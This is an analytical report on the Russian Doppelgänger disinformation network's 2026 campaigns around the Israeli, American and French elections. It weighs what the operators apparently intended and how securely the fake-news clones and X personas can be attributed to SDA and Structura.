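The length of the registrations would help to decide between these explanations. If the operators paid for one year, they had to renew in May 2026, when ClearSky's count of articles begins, and renewing would be better evidence of a plan than the original purchase. If they paid for two years, they keep the addresses until May 2027, just after the French vote, unless they lose them sooner.

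## The messages, and in what sense they targeted three elections

The posts that spread these links were a sentence or two long, written in the first person, and meant to make readers feel afraid, angry or betrayed. Alethea sorted the posts into six narratives.

| Narrative | What a persona wrote |
|---|---|
| America betrayed Israel over Iran | "they chose a nuclear-obsessed dictatorship over us" |
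| Losing the support of both US parties means Israel's destruction | "I fear the day Democrats and Republicans compete to sanction Israel" |
| US institutions are hostile to Israel | The Senate's actions are "blatantly antisemitic" |
| Turkey is an aggressor | Ankara is making a "bid for regional hegemony" |
| Israel is becoming unlivable | "I keep a go-bag by the door, ready to flee to the airport" |
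| Macron is destroying France | "He would rather fund distant wars than French people in difficulty" (translated) |

The fake articles supplied supposed facts to support the posts. The post about the Senate linked to a story on the Walla! clone claiming that 19 Democratic senators were proposing sanctions over settlement building in E1, a part of the West Bank just east of Jerusalem. Other articles claimed that Turkey was building a "bridgehead" in Iraq and heading for war. To make emigration look sensible, the operators wrote about housing costs, shrinking pensions and a supposed kidnapping warning from Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. An article on the Le Parisien clone claimed that Macron had "admitted" that Europe lost its industrial edge when it lost cheap Russian gas.

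Alethea says the first three narratives are aimed at American politics, and the one about Macron is clearly meant for French voters. The intended audience of the other two is less clear. Posts about leaving Israel make most sense as messages to Israelis, since only they can make that decision. The posts about Turkey could influence both Israelis and Americans, since Israel is a close American ally and Turkey belongs to NATO.

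### Why supposed Israelis write in English

If the operators wanted to tell Americans that Democrats had abandoned Israel, an invented Israeli would seem more credible than another invented American. An American who says this on X three weeks before an election looks like one more partisan. An Israeli woman who says she is frightened seems to be speaking from experience, and she has no obvious stake in who wins a Senate seat. The Hebrew memes add to that impression, even for people who can't read them.

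A foreign persona may also have practical advantages, since it needs no home town or voting history and readers will forgive small mistakes in its English.

The same post that Americans read as an accusation against their politicians can also influence Israelis, many of whom read English. They read it as a warning that their country's most important ally is leaving. According to Davar's summary of the study by the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) and FakeReporter, Doppelgänger's activity in Israel concentrated on undermining trust in relations with the United States.

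Alethea concludes that the network was using Israel as a wedge issue to turn voters against Democrats. The posts it quotes support this less clearly than the articles do. One, written when the president was a Republican, complains about America as a whole. Another is a scenario in which both parties compete to punish Israel, and the one about the Senate attacks a chamber that Republicans controlled. A reader who believed these posts would have at least as much reason to blame Republicans. The article about the 19 senators and the AI-generated picture of the donkey do blame Democrats. Alethea saw many more posts than it quoted, so its reading may well be right, but in these examples the attack on Democrats is mostly in the pictures and links.

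### What changed since 2024, and what it has to do with Ukraine

In early 2024 the network had a different message for Americans. Alethea found accounts posing as conservative voters who wanted the money for Ukraine spent on border security and economic problems at home. In German, the network made the same demand of the government in Berlin and took up the farmers' protests. Alethea thought the Kremlin had stopped stirring up both sides of American politics and now had one aim, to weaken support for Ukraine. In practice that meant helping conservative candidates, though Alethea had no evidence that any of them knew about it. Alethea also expected the themes to change as the operators learned what caught on.

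The change is less complete than it looks, since one persona from February 2024 already posed as an Israeli writing in English to complain about American sanctions on four Israeli citizens. The operators evidently don't need a consistent position on Israel. In 2024 some of their supposed American conservatives wanted aid to Israel cut as well, and two years later the network was warning that Israel faced destruction if it lost American support.

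None of the English posts that Alethea quotes mentions Ukraine. But Clemson researcher Darren Linvill said in a story carried by KPBS that Ukraine "is and has to be" Russia's main issue, and posts about Israel could serve Russia's interest in Ukraine in several ways.

The most direct benefit to Russia is through Congress. American intelligence officials have long said that Russia attacks Democrats as part of its effort to erode support for Ukraine. If voters who care about Israel desert Democratic candidates who would have voted for aid to Ukraine, Russia benefits without anyone having to argue about Ukraine.

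Alethea suggests another route, in which every American ally, Ukraine included, concludes from the story of Israel's betrayal that Washington can't be trusted. This seems less plausible, because the people who would have to draw that conclusion are in Kyiv and other allied capitals, while the operators wrote these posts mainly for Americans and Israelis. The posts about Turkey are easier to explain, because Turkey is Russia's rival in Syria and the Black Sea, and a quarrel between Turkey and an American ally would strain NATO, whose members arm Ukraine.

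The posts about fleeing Israel have the weakest connection to Ukraine. They fit better with a general wish to make countries close to the United States look as if they are falling apart. Almost any anti-Western message can easily be linked to Ukraine, so such a link is poor evidence of why the operators chose a subject. They may simply have chosen a dispute that was already bitter. Linvill thinks that it is very hard to persuade anybody of anything, but that propagandists can reinforce what people already believe.

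The French posts need no such interpretation, because they repeat almost unchanged the 2024 argument that money for Ukraine is taken from people at home. The article about Russian gas returns to the 2022 stories that sanctions would leave Europeans short of gas.

### France before the unrest of 17 October

The operators had been addressing the French for about a month before Alethea's October wave. Alliance4Europe, a non-profit that campaigns for European democracy, first published its *EU Unrest Report* (2026) on 22 October. The report describes 639 coordinated messages from a network of bots in the six weeks before 17 October, when demonstrations across France turned into riots. Alliance4Europe attributes the bots, which posted in French, German, English and Polish, to Doppelgänger with high confidence. The messages drew roughly 7.4 million views, or about 11,600 each.

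The protests were French in origin. According to the Greek news site Enikos, they grew out of a teachers' strike at a school in Créteil, near Paris, on 17 September and spread to hundreds of schools. By 17 October they had drawn 550,000 people according to the police, or 800,000 according to the unions. The demonstrators were angry about the cost of living, inequality and the decline of public services. Rioters attacked public buildings in several cities, and the town hall in Limoges burned.

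Alliance4Europe collected 547,471 posts in nine languages from X, Telegram, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and news sites, as well as 12,839 comments under the most-viewed videos. In the updated November edition of its study, the data run from 11 October to 6 November, so most of this material probably shows how people described the unrest rather than what led up to it. The researchers traced the Russian operations back further, to 1 September. They mapped the accounts, reconstructed the infrastructure behind them, and found that 23 of the network's redirect sites shared one IP address. The 16 throwaway domains Alethea identified similarly depended on one redirect server.

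The messages blamed Ukraine for real grievances. One read, in translation, "Every euro for Kyiv is a euro stolen from our common prosperity". Others referred to the yellow vests, the movement that began in 2018 against rising fuel prices and a carbon tax. The bots mainly attacked centrist and democratic-left politicians, and those who favour the EU and Ukraine. But they also praised some measures proposed by Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the radical left leader, and an unnamed "patriot" candidate, presumably from the radical right. Alliance4Europe concludes that the operators back no particular party and want France to stop supporting Ukraine.

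Alethea's French personas posted within the same six weeks, so the 639 messages may include some of theirs.

Alliance4Europe found no evidence that any foreign actor helped to start the protests, although the bots were apparently active before the strike in Créteil. VIGINUM examined the online mobilisation before the demonstrations and found only limited foreign influence, according to a Le Monde report relayed by Enikos. A simpler explanation for the bots' early start is that the operation was continuing in September what it had done for years, telling Europeans that they are paying for Ukraine.

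An internal EU assessment covering 7 to 21 October also found no evidence that Moscow or anyone else had instigated or escalated the protests, and called the activity "the opportunistic exploitation of unrest". Reuters' account of it appears in the Straits Times as *Covert Russian network exploited French riots on social media, EU report says*. The assessment named the network as Operation Overload, or Matryoshka, so it is not direct evidence about Doppelgänger. Alliance4Europe goes further, writing that foreign actors worked to inflame public anger before and after the protests. The two findings are compatible, since people can try to inflame a protest without affecting it.

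### Timing, audience and candidates

Alethea's title describes the network as "targeting" three elections. That could mean that the posts appeared shortly before a vote, addressed voters, or discussed the candidates, or that the operators wanted to change the result. The evidence is much stronger for some of these meanings than for others, and it differs by country.

Timing is the easiest evidence of targeting to establish, but also the weakest. The October posts appeared within four weeks of the Israeli and American votes. But Doppelgänger has been running since 2022 in countries that hold frequent elections, so a burst of posts before a vote is significant only if it exceeds the operation's usual output. There is some evidence that it did, since American officials confirmed to the New York Times, according to LB.ua, that Russian campaigns had become more active in all three countries. In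 Israel, the anniversary of the Hamas attack explains the choice of day at least as well as the election does. In France, the presidential vote was six months away, and the protest movement gave the operators a more immediate reason to post.

The French posts were for French readers and the Hebrew articles for Israelis. It is less clear that the English material was meant for Americans, because people read English all over the world. The amplifiers also replied in busy threads of all kinds, including those under celebrity news and sports accounts. Anyone trying to move votes efficiently would concentrate on close states and districts. The amplifiers' choice of threads suggests that they wanted traffic and had no particular interest in swing voters.

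A message about one country can also be meant for readers in another. The messages about frightened Israelis were partly meant for Americans, and other people used the French riots in a similar way. Alliance4Europe found that roughly one in 33 posts in French directly blamed migrants or Islam for the unrest, compared with nearly one in five in English. An unfounded story blaming immigrants for the fire at Limoges town hall circulated 3.6 times as much in English as in French. Russian state outlets, far-right influencers and American media all helped to retell the riots as a story about migration, so these figures don't measure Doppelgänger's work. But Doppelgänger's bots were posting in German, English and Polish before the riots, which suggests that its operators also had readers outside France in mind.

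The operators targeted candidates mainly in France, which was due to vote last of the three countries. The French clones attack the likely contenders of 2027 by name, and the bots that Alliance4Europe studied supported some kinds of politician and opposed others. In August the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, rejected a French state agency's allegations of disinformation about the 2027 elections.

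According to Davar, Doppelgänger's activity in Israel was not designed to support particular candidates. In the American examples that Alethea describes, Doppelgänger attacked a party and the Senate but no individual candidate. Other Russian operations did attack individual candidates. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, linked fabricated corruption stories about two Democratic senators, Cory Booker and John Hickenlooper, to Matryoshka. The faked videos about a Senate candidate came from Storm-1516.

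### Whether the operators wanted to change the results

The INSS report of 22 October distinguishes, according to Mako, between trying to influence an election and using the election period to step up existing influence efforts. Its six authors judged that most of the activity they examined was of the second kind. Israelis argue more about politics and pay more attention to it before a vote, which makes the period a good time to wear down their trust in institutions and in one another. The authors expected the effort, which had begun before the election, to continue after it. They thought that changing how Israelis voted was at most a secondary aim.

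The INSS report covers an Iranian effort and the pro-Hamas network Isnad as well as Doppelgänger, so "most of the activity" is not a finding about Doppelgänger alone. INSS monitored Isnad itself, using a collection tool from the company Xpoz, but for the Russian operation it appears to have relied largely on the work of Alethea and ClearSky. INSS and Alethea are therefore mostly interpreting the same evidence, so their agreement about what happened in Israel should not count as independent confirmation.

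Doppelgänger's history in Israel supports the INSS interpretation. The operators cloned Mako's site in 2023, and fake articles had been accumulating on the Walla! clone since May 2026. The think tank JISS had described the operation's interference in Israeli politics well before the campaign, and asked whether it would intensify for the 2026 vote. It is also hard to say which Israeli party the October posts would have helped. A voter who fears that Israel is losing American support might blame Netanyahu and vote against him, or might want to keep an experienced leader in a crisis.

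Israeli officials also spoke mainly of damage to trust. World Israel News' *Israel cracks down on foreign attempts to influence upcoming Knesset election* (2026) quotes Din Livne, acting director-general of the Central Elections Committee, who warned of foreign campaigns to undermine Israelis' trust in the elections. One could call such campaigns election interference even if the people behind them don't care who wins.

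The main evidence on the other side is thin. Two days before the vote, The Times of Israel's *Cybersecurity company linked to Shin Bet thwarted Russian election interference bid* (2026) relayed a report by Israel's Channel 12 that a private company working with Shin Bet had stopped a Russian attempt to influence the results. The company had reportedly dealt with about 80 fake accounts meant to spread "violent and divisive discourse", which the operators might have wanted even without a favourite in the race. Channel 12 named neither the company nor a source, and the article does not mention Doppelgänger.

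According to LB.ua, classified assessments reported by the New York Times in September indicated that the Kremlin had authorised social media content to sharpen political disputes among Americans. If so, Russia did more before the midterms than let an old campaign continue, which is a stronger finding than the one INSS made about Israel. But the stated purpose was to divide Americans, so the Kremlin may have no strong preference about which side wins.

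In the same assessments, the intelligence agencies found no attempt to interfere with voting equipment in a way that would endanger the vote, and thought Moscow might care more about presidential elections than midterms. Some officials considered the campaign smaller and less coordinated than some earlier Russian efforts. It is also unclear whether the campaign was Doppelgänger's. The Ukrainian magazine Focus identifies the wave visible in September as Matryoshka's, and Alethea's personas did not post until October. The assessments are therefore good evidence of Russian policy but only indirect evidence of what Doppelgänger's operators intended.

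In October, two senior Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, described a second classified report that comes closer to showing that Russia preferred certain election results. They said it showed Russia opposing candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. Fakti's *Russia is waging a covert campaign against pro-Ukrainian candidates in the US*, which draws on Politico's reporting, adds that the lawmakers named no specific candidates. Himes also spoke of an attempt to create "a sense of chaos and anarchy", which is a different aim.

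The campaigns researchers could see were more one-sided. Jean Le Roux of Graphika noted that Republican candidates were not facing comparable attacks. Both observations could be true if the operators regard Democrats as the more dependable supporters of Ukraine. Or the secret report may cover attacks on Republicans that the public hasn't seen.

Lisa Kaplan of Alethea told the reporters that in the final stretch such posts were meant less to change people's views than to affect turnout by stirring up anger or fear. This is a more plausible goal than conversion, because a voter who already worries about Israel needs only a reason to vote or stay at home. However, Kaplan is inferring the goal from the posts' emotional tone, which would have been much the same if the operators only wanted people to be angry.

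The case for electoral intent is strongest in France. The operators attack pro-Ukraine politicians as a group and have praised parts of both the radical left and what looks like the nationalist right. We would expect this if they wanted a president who would cut aid to Ukraine and did not mind which one. The EU assessment also noted that unrest gives outsiders a chance to shape public perceptions before elections.

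David Colon, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, argues in his preface to the November edition of Alliance4Europe's study that Moscow sees the election of a friendly government as a means of doing lasting damage to democratic states, not as an end in itself. This is a useful warning against treating an election as the whole of Russia's plan, but if a friendly president would help Moscow get what it wants, its operators still have a reason to try to get one elected. With the race still open, they could attack the likely contenders without yet choosing among the rest.

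## How Alethea tied the October accounts to Doppelgänger

Judging what the operators wanted requires knowing who they were. Alethea claims that the October accounts and fake sites are a new wave of Doppelgänger, and that SDA and Structura run Doppelgänger at the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration. Alethea investigated the accounts itself, but it relies on Western governments and leaked documents for the second claim.

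Alethea could be wrong about who directs Doppelgänger and still be right about which accounts belong to it. In March 2024, Alethea tied an earlier network to Doppelgänger and judged that it was probably furthering the work of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In 2026, Alethea named SDA and Structura as being behind the operation and did not mention the GRU.

### What "high confidence" means

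American intelligence analysts rate both how likely a judgement is to be true and how good the basis for it is. They express likelihood with terms such as "likely" or "almost certainly". Their confidence level depends on the number and quality of the sources and on how much they have had to assume. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The agencies' written standards tell analysts not to combine likelihood and confidence in one sentence, because readers confuse them.

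A judgement made with high confidence can be wrong, as it was in October 2002, when American intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

As a private company, Alethea can set its own threshold for confidence. In its 2024 report, it called the link to Doppelgänger almost certain in one place and gave it high confidence in another, so neither phrase should be read as a percentage. But Alethea evidently doesn't give its top grade to every plausible guess. That year it had only moderate confidence that a British-registered company behind part of the redirect chain was a shell, although it had found no trace of the company beyond its registration and an IP address.

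### The four grounds

Alethea's case that the October network is Doppelgänger has four premises:

- The accounts used Invisible Ink, the method of placing textless quote-posts in reply threads, to spread first-person messages from personas who posted once each.
- The links led through a four-stage redirect chain like those in earlier waves.
- Doppelgänger had already copied all three news outlets, and only the domain endings were new.
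- Somebody registered the two French addresses seven seconds apart on 12 May 2025, and the Israeli one 90 minutes later.

The October operators used Invisible Ink, as Doppelgänger's had in 2024. DFRLab saw much the same thing in January 2025, shortly after a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas took effect. An account writing as an Israeli questioned the truce and linked to a fake Walla! article. Within 15 hours, more than 300 accounts had pushed the post in over 1,000 replies, some of them under posts about Bitcoin, American football and K-pop. DFRLab did this work separately, so the evidence of continuity doesn't depend on Alethea's judgement alone.

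But anyone with a supply of accounts and a way to automate them could have copied the technique from Alethea's 2024 report, which explains it with diagrams. The technique is therefore useful evidence that Doppelgänger ran the October accounts, but it is far from conclusive.

The redirect chain is weaker evidence. Qurium (2024) published the chain's steps that July, under the acronym FIKED, so a competent imitator could have built the October chain from that description.

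Alethea had better technical evidence for the 2024 network than for the October accounts. One link in the 2024 network led to electionwatch[.]live, a fake outlet that Recorded Future had already attributed to Doppelgänger, and three other domains Alethea examined had appeared in Recorded Future's work. An outsider can copy a pattern much more easily than it can get control of the operation's domains. None of Alethea's four grounds for the October attribution involves a reused domain or server.

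The earlier clones of the three outlets are well documented. Euronews adds another clone of Le Parisien, leparisien[.]ltd, which French officials exposed in 2023. DomainTools calls the reuse of a name under a new domain ending "a very high-confidence linkage signal", but its examples are names that the operation invented, such as rrn[.]media, which became rrn[.]so. Hardly anyone else would choose "rrn". The signal is much weaker for copies of real newspapers, because anyone forging Le Parisien would naturally use "leparisien".

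The choice of outlets is more distinctive than the spelling. A fraudster who wanted French readers would have no use for a Hebrew news site, but Doppelgänger has cloned both French and Hebrew sites for years. According to INSS (2024), more than 2,000 X accounts posted nearly 3,000 links to articles on clones of the Israeli sites Walla! and Liberal on the night of 20–21 November 2023, while the operation promoted its German, French and Ukrainian clones in even greater numbers. DFRLab found that Walla!, Le Parisien and Le Point were all among the outlets copied in early 2025. Few people other than Doppelgänger's operators would have a reason to copy this combination of outlets, although an imitator could have taken the list from DFRLab.

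The registration times are good evidence that one buyer acquired the three addresses, so evidence about one of the clones also counts for the other two. The seven seconds between the French registrations are hard to explain as chance. The 90-minute gap before the Israeli registration would be weak evidence alone, but all three clones also received visitors from the same redirect server, which is stronger evidence of a link than the timing. In its first investigation, Qurium similarly concluded from the hosting, certificates and registrars of more than 50 fake sites that a single actor was probably running them. The registration times don't identify the buyer, however, so they add almost nothing to the case for Doppelgänger in particular.

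### What an independent record adds

Gridinsoft's *Leparisien.fans Scam Website* (2025), the result of an automated security check, shows that the fake Le Parisien address was registered at 14:21:13 UTC on 12 May 2025, which confirms Alethea's date. The check also labelled the site a scam, but that label is of little use because the scanner found no articles there.

It also names the registered owner as Njalla, a service that buys domains in its own name so that its customers can stay anonymous. In 2024 Alethea had found that the earlier clones, walla[.]re and lepoint[.]foo, were registered through a Njalla subsidiary. This connects the old clones to at least one of the new ones, though Alethea does not list it among its four grounds. The connection is modest, because plenty of people want anonymity, but a casual imitator could easily have missed the subsidiary, which Alethea mentioned only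 near the end of its 2024 report. Alethea treated the subsidiary as a hint of GRU involvement because GRU hackers had used the same company, but a shared privacy service is too weak a basis for that inference.

The registration was for one year, so the operators must have renewed it in May 2026, which suggests a plan unless the renewal was automatic. In August 2025, three months after the purchase, the scanner found only a server's default test page at the address. Unless cloaking hid it from the scanner, there was no fake Le Parisien there at the time, which is hard to reconcile with Alethea's statement that the operators built and maintained the sites for 17 months.

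### Coincidence or imitation

Suppose, for illustration, that an unrelated network had a one-in-ten chance of sharing each of three traits with Doppelgänger: its amplification technique, its kind of redirect chain and the outlets it copied. If these were independent, the chance of sharing all three would be one in a thousand, which makes coincidence a poor explanation of the October network.

Alethea's evidence is much better at ruling out coincidence than imitation. Someone who set out to copy Doppelgänger would copy all three features together, so once one matched, we would largely expect the others to match too.

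Motive and effort are the better arguments against imitation. An imitator who wanted Russia to be blamed would need somebody to notice the activity, but these operators used a technique that hides it from keyword searches. They also kept at least one address for 17 months. Their messages share odd details with older Doppelgänger messages. In December 2024, DFRLab found Doppelgänger accounts posting English messages that accused the Biden administration of abandoning Israel, with Hebrew text in the accompanying pictures. The October personas made much the same complaint in the same mixture of languages.

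Anyone imitating Doppelgänger would have needed to study it closely, share Russia's interests and have money to spend. So if Alethea is wrong, another Russian contractor most likely ran the network, perhaps one employing people who had worked on Doppelgänger.

One leaked instruction seems to count against Alethea's attribution. JISS's *The Shin Bet Must Confront Russian Political Interference in Israel* reports that in June 2024 officials chosen by the Kremlin told Doppelgänger's operators to concentrate on France and Germany and "not to touch Israel and Turkey". The October network wrote mostly about Israel and also attacked Turkey.

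JISS takes the instruction to mean that the operators should keep their work on those two countries small and unchanged. But the instruction was 28 months old by October 2026, and the operators had apparently stopped following it in Israel. By the end of July 2025 at the latest, their Hebrew campaign on Facebook had turned against Netanyahu, and 56 of the 70 posts that JISS examined from that period opposed him. These were written as if by his opponents, whereas earlier posts were written as if by government supporters or average Israelis. Since the operators changed their approach in Israel, they could also have changed it in Turkey.

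### Tools for sale and Turkish labels

Alethea acknowledges that commercial vendors sell bulk accounts, cloaking redirects and cloned sites. A method that anyone can buy does not identify the person using it, and Alethea's only answer is that the October accounts match Doppelgänger on all four grounds. But commercial tools do not rule out Doppelgänger, since its operators can buy from the same vendors. Qurium found them using the advertising program Keitaro as early as 2022.

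The objection is strongest for the amplifiers. Their similar handles, empty profiles and shared creation date may be typical of the accounts a vendor sells. If the same kind of account turned up in another campaign, that would be evidence that both campaigns used the same vendor, but only weak evidence that the same customer was behind them.

Most of the amplifiers carried X location labels showing Android connections in Turkey. Alethea discounts these labels because they reflect where an account connects to the internet, which a user can disguise. It also found no evidence linking the accounts to Turkish actors, and it considers a Turkish sponsor highly unlikely because the network attacks Turkey. X itself warns users when an account may be disguising its location. According to KPBS, the account that first posted Storm-1516's fake videos of a Senate candidate claimed to be in the United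 States, but X flagged that it might be using a proxy.

The content of the posts is a convincing argument against sponsorship by the Turkish government, but not against a Turkish supplier of accounts, who need not know or care what the customer posts. Such a supplier would be compatible with Alethea's conclusion.

The reference to Android fits the attribution less well. In 2024 Alethea found that the network posted only through X's website, never through a mobile app. If the October labels are accurate, the operators had changed their tools or their supplier. Either change would be ordinary over two and a half years, but it is still a difference from the earlier network, and Alethea lists only similarities in its four grounds for the attribution.

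### Why Stormkiller reached only moderate confidence

Alethea was more cautious in *Stormkiller*, its paper on a network of 77 accounts that it investigated in September 2024, after the US Justice Department published its affidavit about SDA. The accounts began spreading fake videos in which well-known investigators blamed Ukraine for Russian influence operations. One video carried Microsoft's branding and attributed the claim that Matryoshka was a Ukrainian project to Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, who publicly called the video a fake. Alethea took the name Stormkiller from "Storm", Microsoft's label for such groups, and from the network's apparent aim of killing the allegations.

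Alethea had only moderate confidence that these accounts were related to Matryoshka, based on similar content and behavior, such as pestering newsrooms to check their fakes. The accounts also quote-posted one another in replies, but they usually added text when replying to news outlets, unlike the Invisible Ink accounts. Alethea did not see them link to cloned news sites, so it had no such sites to compare.

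| | Invisible Ink, March 2024 | Stormkiller, September 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation named | Doppelgänger | Matryoshka | Doppelgänger |
| Behaviour of accounts | Matched outside reports, with a new amplification method | Similar, with known exceptions | Matched the 2024 method |
| Websites | Included domains already tied to the operation | No links to cloned news sites | New domains, familiar outlets and redirects |
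| Confidence | High | Moderate | High |

The evidence tying the October accounts to Doppelgänger is stronger than it was for Stormkiller, because Alethea could compare websites as well as accounts. It is weaker than in March 2024, when some of the websites were already known to belong to Doppelgänger. High confidence seems defensible for October, but the same grade covers two cases of different strength.

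Alethea also wrote in *Stormkiller* that its findings supported the idea of an ecosystem in which Russian operations share content and tactics. That is a good reason not to identify an operation by its technique alone. The report related the accounts to Matryoshka, which others had associated with Doppelgänger, and others had in turn attributed Doppelgänger to SDA. A later web summary less cautiously omits these intermediate steps and gives the attribution as SDA and Storm-1679, with moderate confidence.

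### Who else has confirmed the finding

Nobody outside Alethea has publicly confirmed its full attribution. American officials told the New York Times, according to LB.ua, that they knew Doppelgänger and SDA had become more active but did not know of this particular campaign.

The officials could easily have been unaware of a three-day campaign on X, so their remark about not knowing of it neither confirms nor denies Alethea's explanation. Their remark about increased activity makes a new Doppelgänger wave, and therefore Alethea's explanation, more plausible, but it doesn't connect Doppelgänger with these accounts. UNN's English summary of the story leaves out the officials' remark about not knowing of the campaign.

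On 14 October, X said it had blocked 13,000 accounts linked to three operations, one each from Iran, Russia and China. UNN's summary calls these accounts "related" to Doppelgänger's activity, but X's announcement didn't go that far, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

ClearSky comes closest to a second source. It documented articles on the Walla! clone from May 2026, so its evidence extends well beyond the three days of posts that Alethea studied. This supports Alethea's account of the fake site, but counting articles can't establish who ran the accounts that amplified it. Alliance4Europe independently attributed French-language bots to Doppelgänger in the same weeks, so other researchers also thought the operation was active on X at the time.

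The INSS report, which drew on Alethea's work, is not a second source, and neither are the many news stories about Alethea's findings.

The fake videos of the Senate candidate drew broader agreement. Darren Linvill at Clemson and several other research groups attributed them to Storm-1516 within days. Alethea published enough account names and addresses for others to try to attribute the October network themselves. DomainTools suggests comparing nameservers, the machines that tell browsers where to find a site, because operators change them less often than IP addresses. Gridinsoft's record lists the two nameservers used by leparisien[.]fans. If older Doppelgänger clones used the same pair, the case for linking the October network to Doppelgänger would be stronger, though not conclusive, because unrelated customers of the same provider can share nameservers.

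### The French sites that Ukraine called Doppelgänger

In 2025 Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, reported more than 200 new fake media sites aimed at France. According to Euromaidan Press, over 140 of them imitated well-known French outlets. The center linked the sites to "Storm-1516, also known as Doppelgänger". Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, repeated the claim that the two are the same operation.

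The confusion is understandable, since Storm-1516's operators also make look-alike sites. In Modern Ghana's *How deepfakes and cloned voices are distorting Europe's elections*, Saman Nazari of Alliance4Europe says they fill these sites with stolen articles, rewritten or translated. He attributes the work to a different organisation from SDA, the Foundation for Battling Injustice, which he calls the successor to the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory" founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin.

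The center's description also points to Storm-1516. The center tied the network to John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom researchers connect with CopyCop, and therefore with Storm-1516. The AI-written articles were often real local stories with pro-Kremlin additions. In one, about the former mayor of Saint-Étienne, the operators inserted praise for Putin. EU DisinfoLab, which gave Doppelgänger its name, does not list Storm-1516 among the operation's aliases.

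The Ukrainian label is therefore wrong for the network as a whole, and the correct label is Storm-1516. A few of the 200 sites could still be Doppelgänger's, but confirming that would require knowing how readers reached each one. Single-use personas on X and a redirect chain led readers to the October clones, and nothing in Alethea's findings connects the clones with Dougan, so they fit Doppelgänger much better than Storm-1516.

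## Who runs Doppelgänger and who gives the orders

The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) is the most detailed public evidence that SDA and Structura take orders from Russia's Presidential Administration, the office that serves Vladimir Putin. An FBI agent wrote the affidavit, which is 277 pages long with its exhibits, to persuade a judge to let the government seize 32 of the operation's domains.

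The agent only had to show probable cause, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The department also filed the affidavit under seal, so nobody from SDA could contest it beforehand. But the agent quotes SDA's own notes, plans and invoices at length, so readers can judge much of the evidence for themselves. These are the main people in it:

| Person | Position | Part in Doppelgänger, according to the agent |
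|---|---|---|
| Sergei Kiriyenko | First deputy chief of staff in the Presidential Administration, former prime minister | Directs and controls the operation |
| Sofia Zakharova | Presidential Administration official | Takes reports to Kiriyenko and brings back instructions |
| Ilya Gambashidze | Head of SDA | Plans campaigns and attends meetings at the Administration |
| Nikolai Tupikin | Head of Structura | Runs the cloned news sites with SDA |
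| Vladimir Tabak | Head of ANO Dialog, another Russian organisation | Runs news brands invented for the operation |

Sofia Zakharova is a different person from Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman.

### Gambashidze's notes and invoices

The evidence against Kiriyenko comes mainly from notes that Gambashidze took on at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. At least eight of the notes refer to "SVK", whom the agent identifies as Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko. Gambashidze also calls this person Sergey. On 16 April 2022, seven weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, SVK told the group to create a "nuclear psychosis" and exaggerate. That August, Gambashidze recorded that articles would go to SVK's office and that three had been "well received" so far. In January 2023 he wrote, "They are expecting fake news from us every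 day."

According to the notes, Kiriyenko ("SVK") called the task impossible in July 2022. The others had earlier talked him into a campaign in five countries, but now he refused, and the group decided to concentrate on Germany. His refusal makes the notes more believable, since a contractor trying to exaggerate his influence would be unlikely to invent it. The notes also suggest that Kiriyenko approved and redirected the work but didn't think of all of it himself.

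The evidence about Putin is much weaker. In a note from 13 January 2023, Gambashidze wrote that the participants had "reported to the President about the project", which suggests that Putin knew about it but doesn't suggest that he gave orders.

The best evidence that SDA was behind the fake articles is its invoices for translations. The FBI found at least 27, and the names of the translated files appear to match headlines on cloned sites. One invoice, dated 18 December 2023, listed six files that matched articles on the fake Washington Post and Fox News sites. The FBI also connected an SDA employee's email account with the account of Journalisten Freikorps, an invented German news brand, because browser cookies indicated that somebody had opened both accounts on the same device.

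The buyers of the domains are harder to identify. They used four invented identities and connected through rented servers. Some paid in cryptocurrency that came from a Russian money changer, who told investigators he did not know his customers. The buyers mostly logged in during Moscow business hours, which is consistent with their working for SDA but does not prove it. The evidence is also weaker against Structura than against SDA, because most of the internal documents the agent quotes are SDA's.

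### Plans for Israel and Jewish Americans

At the meeting on 13 January 2023, Gambashidze was assigned to plan work through the media of expatriate communities. His note pairs Armenia with France, Turkey with Germany, and Israel with the United States. The planners evidently wanted to reach people in one country through their ties to another. They also wanted a list of ways to stir up ethnic, religious, racial and political conflicts in "focus countries".

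SDA later drafted a "Comprehensive Information Outreach Project in Israel", whose full title also covered outreach to Jewish communities in the United States. One stated goal was to influence the 2024 American presidential election. SDA proposed a media project in three languages, targeted advertising, articles in legitimate media, and large numbers of comments from people pretending to be Israelis. Another SDA document showed staff how to write such comments.

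SDA carried out at least some of this. The US Department of Justice lists the Forward, a Jewish American newspaper, among the outlets the operation copied, and DFRLab found that some of the invented American websites targeted Jewish readers.

The October 2026 personas posed as frightened Israelis writing in English, which closely fits this plan that the FBI had obtained by June 2024. The resemblance makes Alethea's attribution more plausible, although anyone could have read and copied the plan after September 2024. SDA also proposed using the method in Mexico, by stirring up anti-American feeling there to influence the same presidential election.

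### The two companies

Gambashidze founded SDA in 2002, according to Bloomberg reporting reproduced by Головне в Україні. He also founded Structura, which has its headquarters next door to SDA's in Moscow. SDA specialises in election campaigns, while Structura advertises experience with bots and website design. Both list the Russian parliament and interior ministry as clients. DomainTools describes a similar division within Doppelgänger, where SDA plans the messages and Structura manages the technical side.

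In 2024 an anonymous source gave German reporters a large set of SDA files and said the company had been hacked, according to an RFE/RL story republished by FinChannel. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study by two Lund University researchers published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, analyzes more than 3,000 of the leaked documents and concludes that SDA turned Western countermeasures to its own advantage. The FBI's documents may come partly from the same files, so the affidavit and the leak may not be independent evidence.

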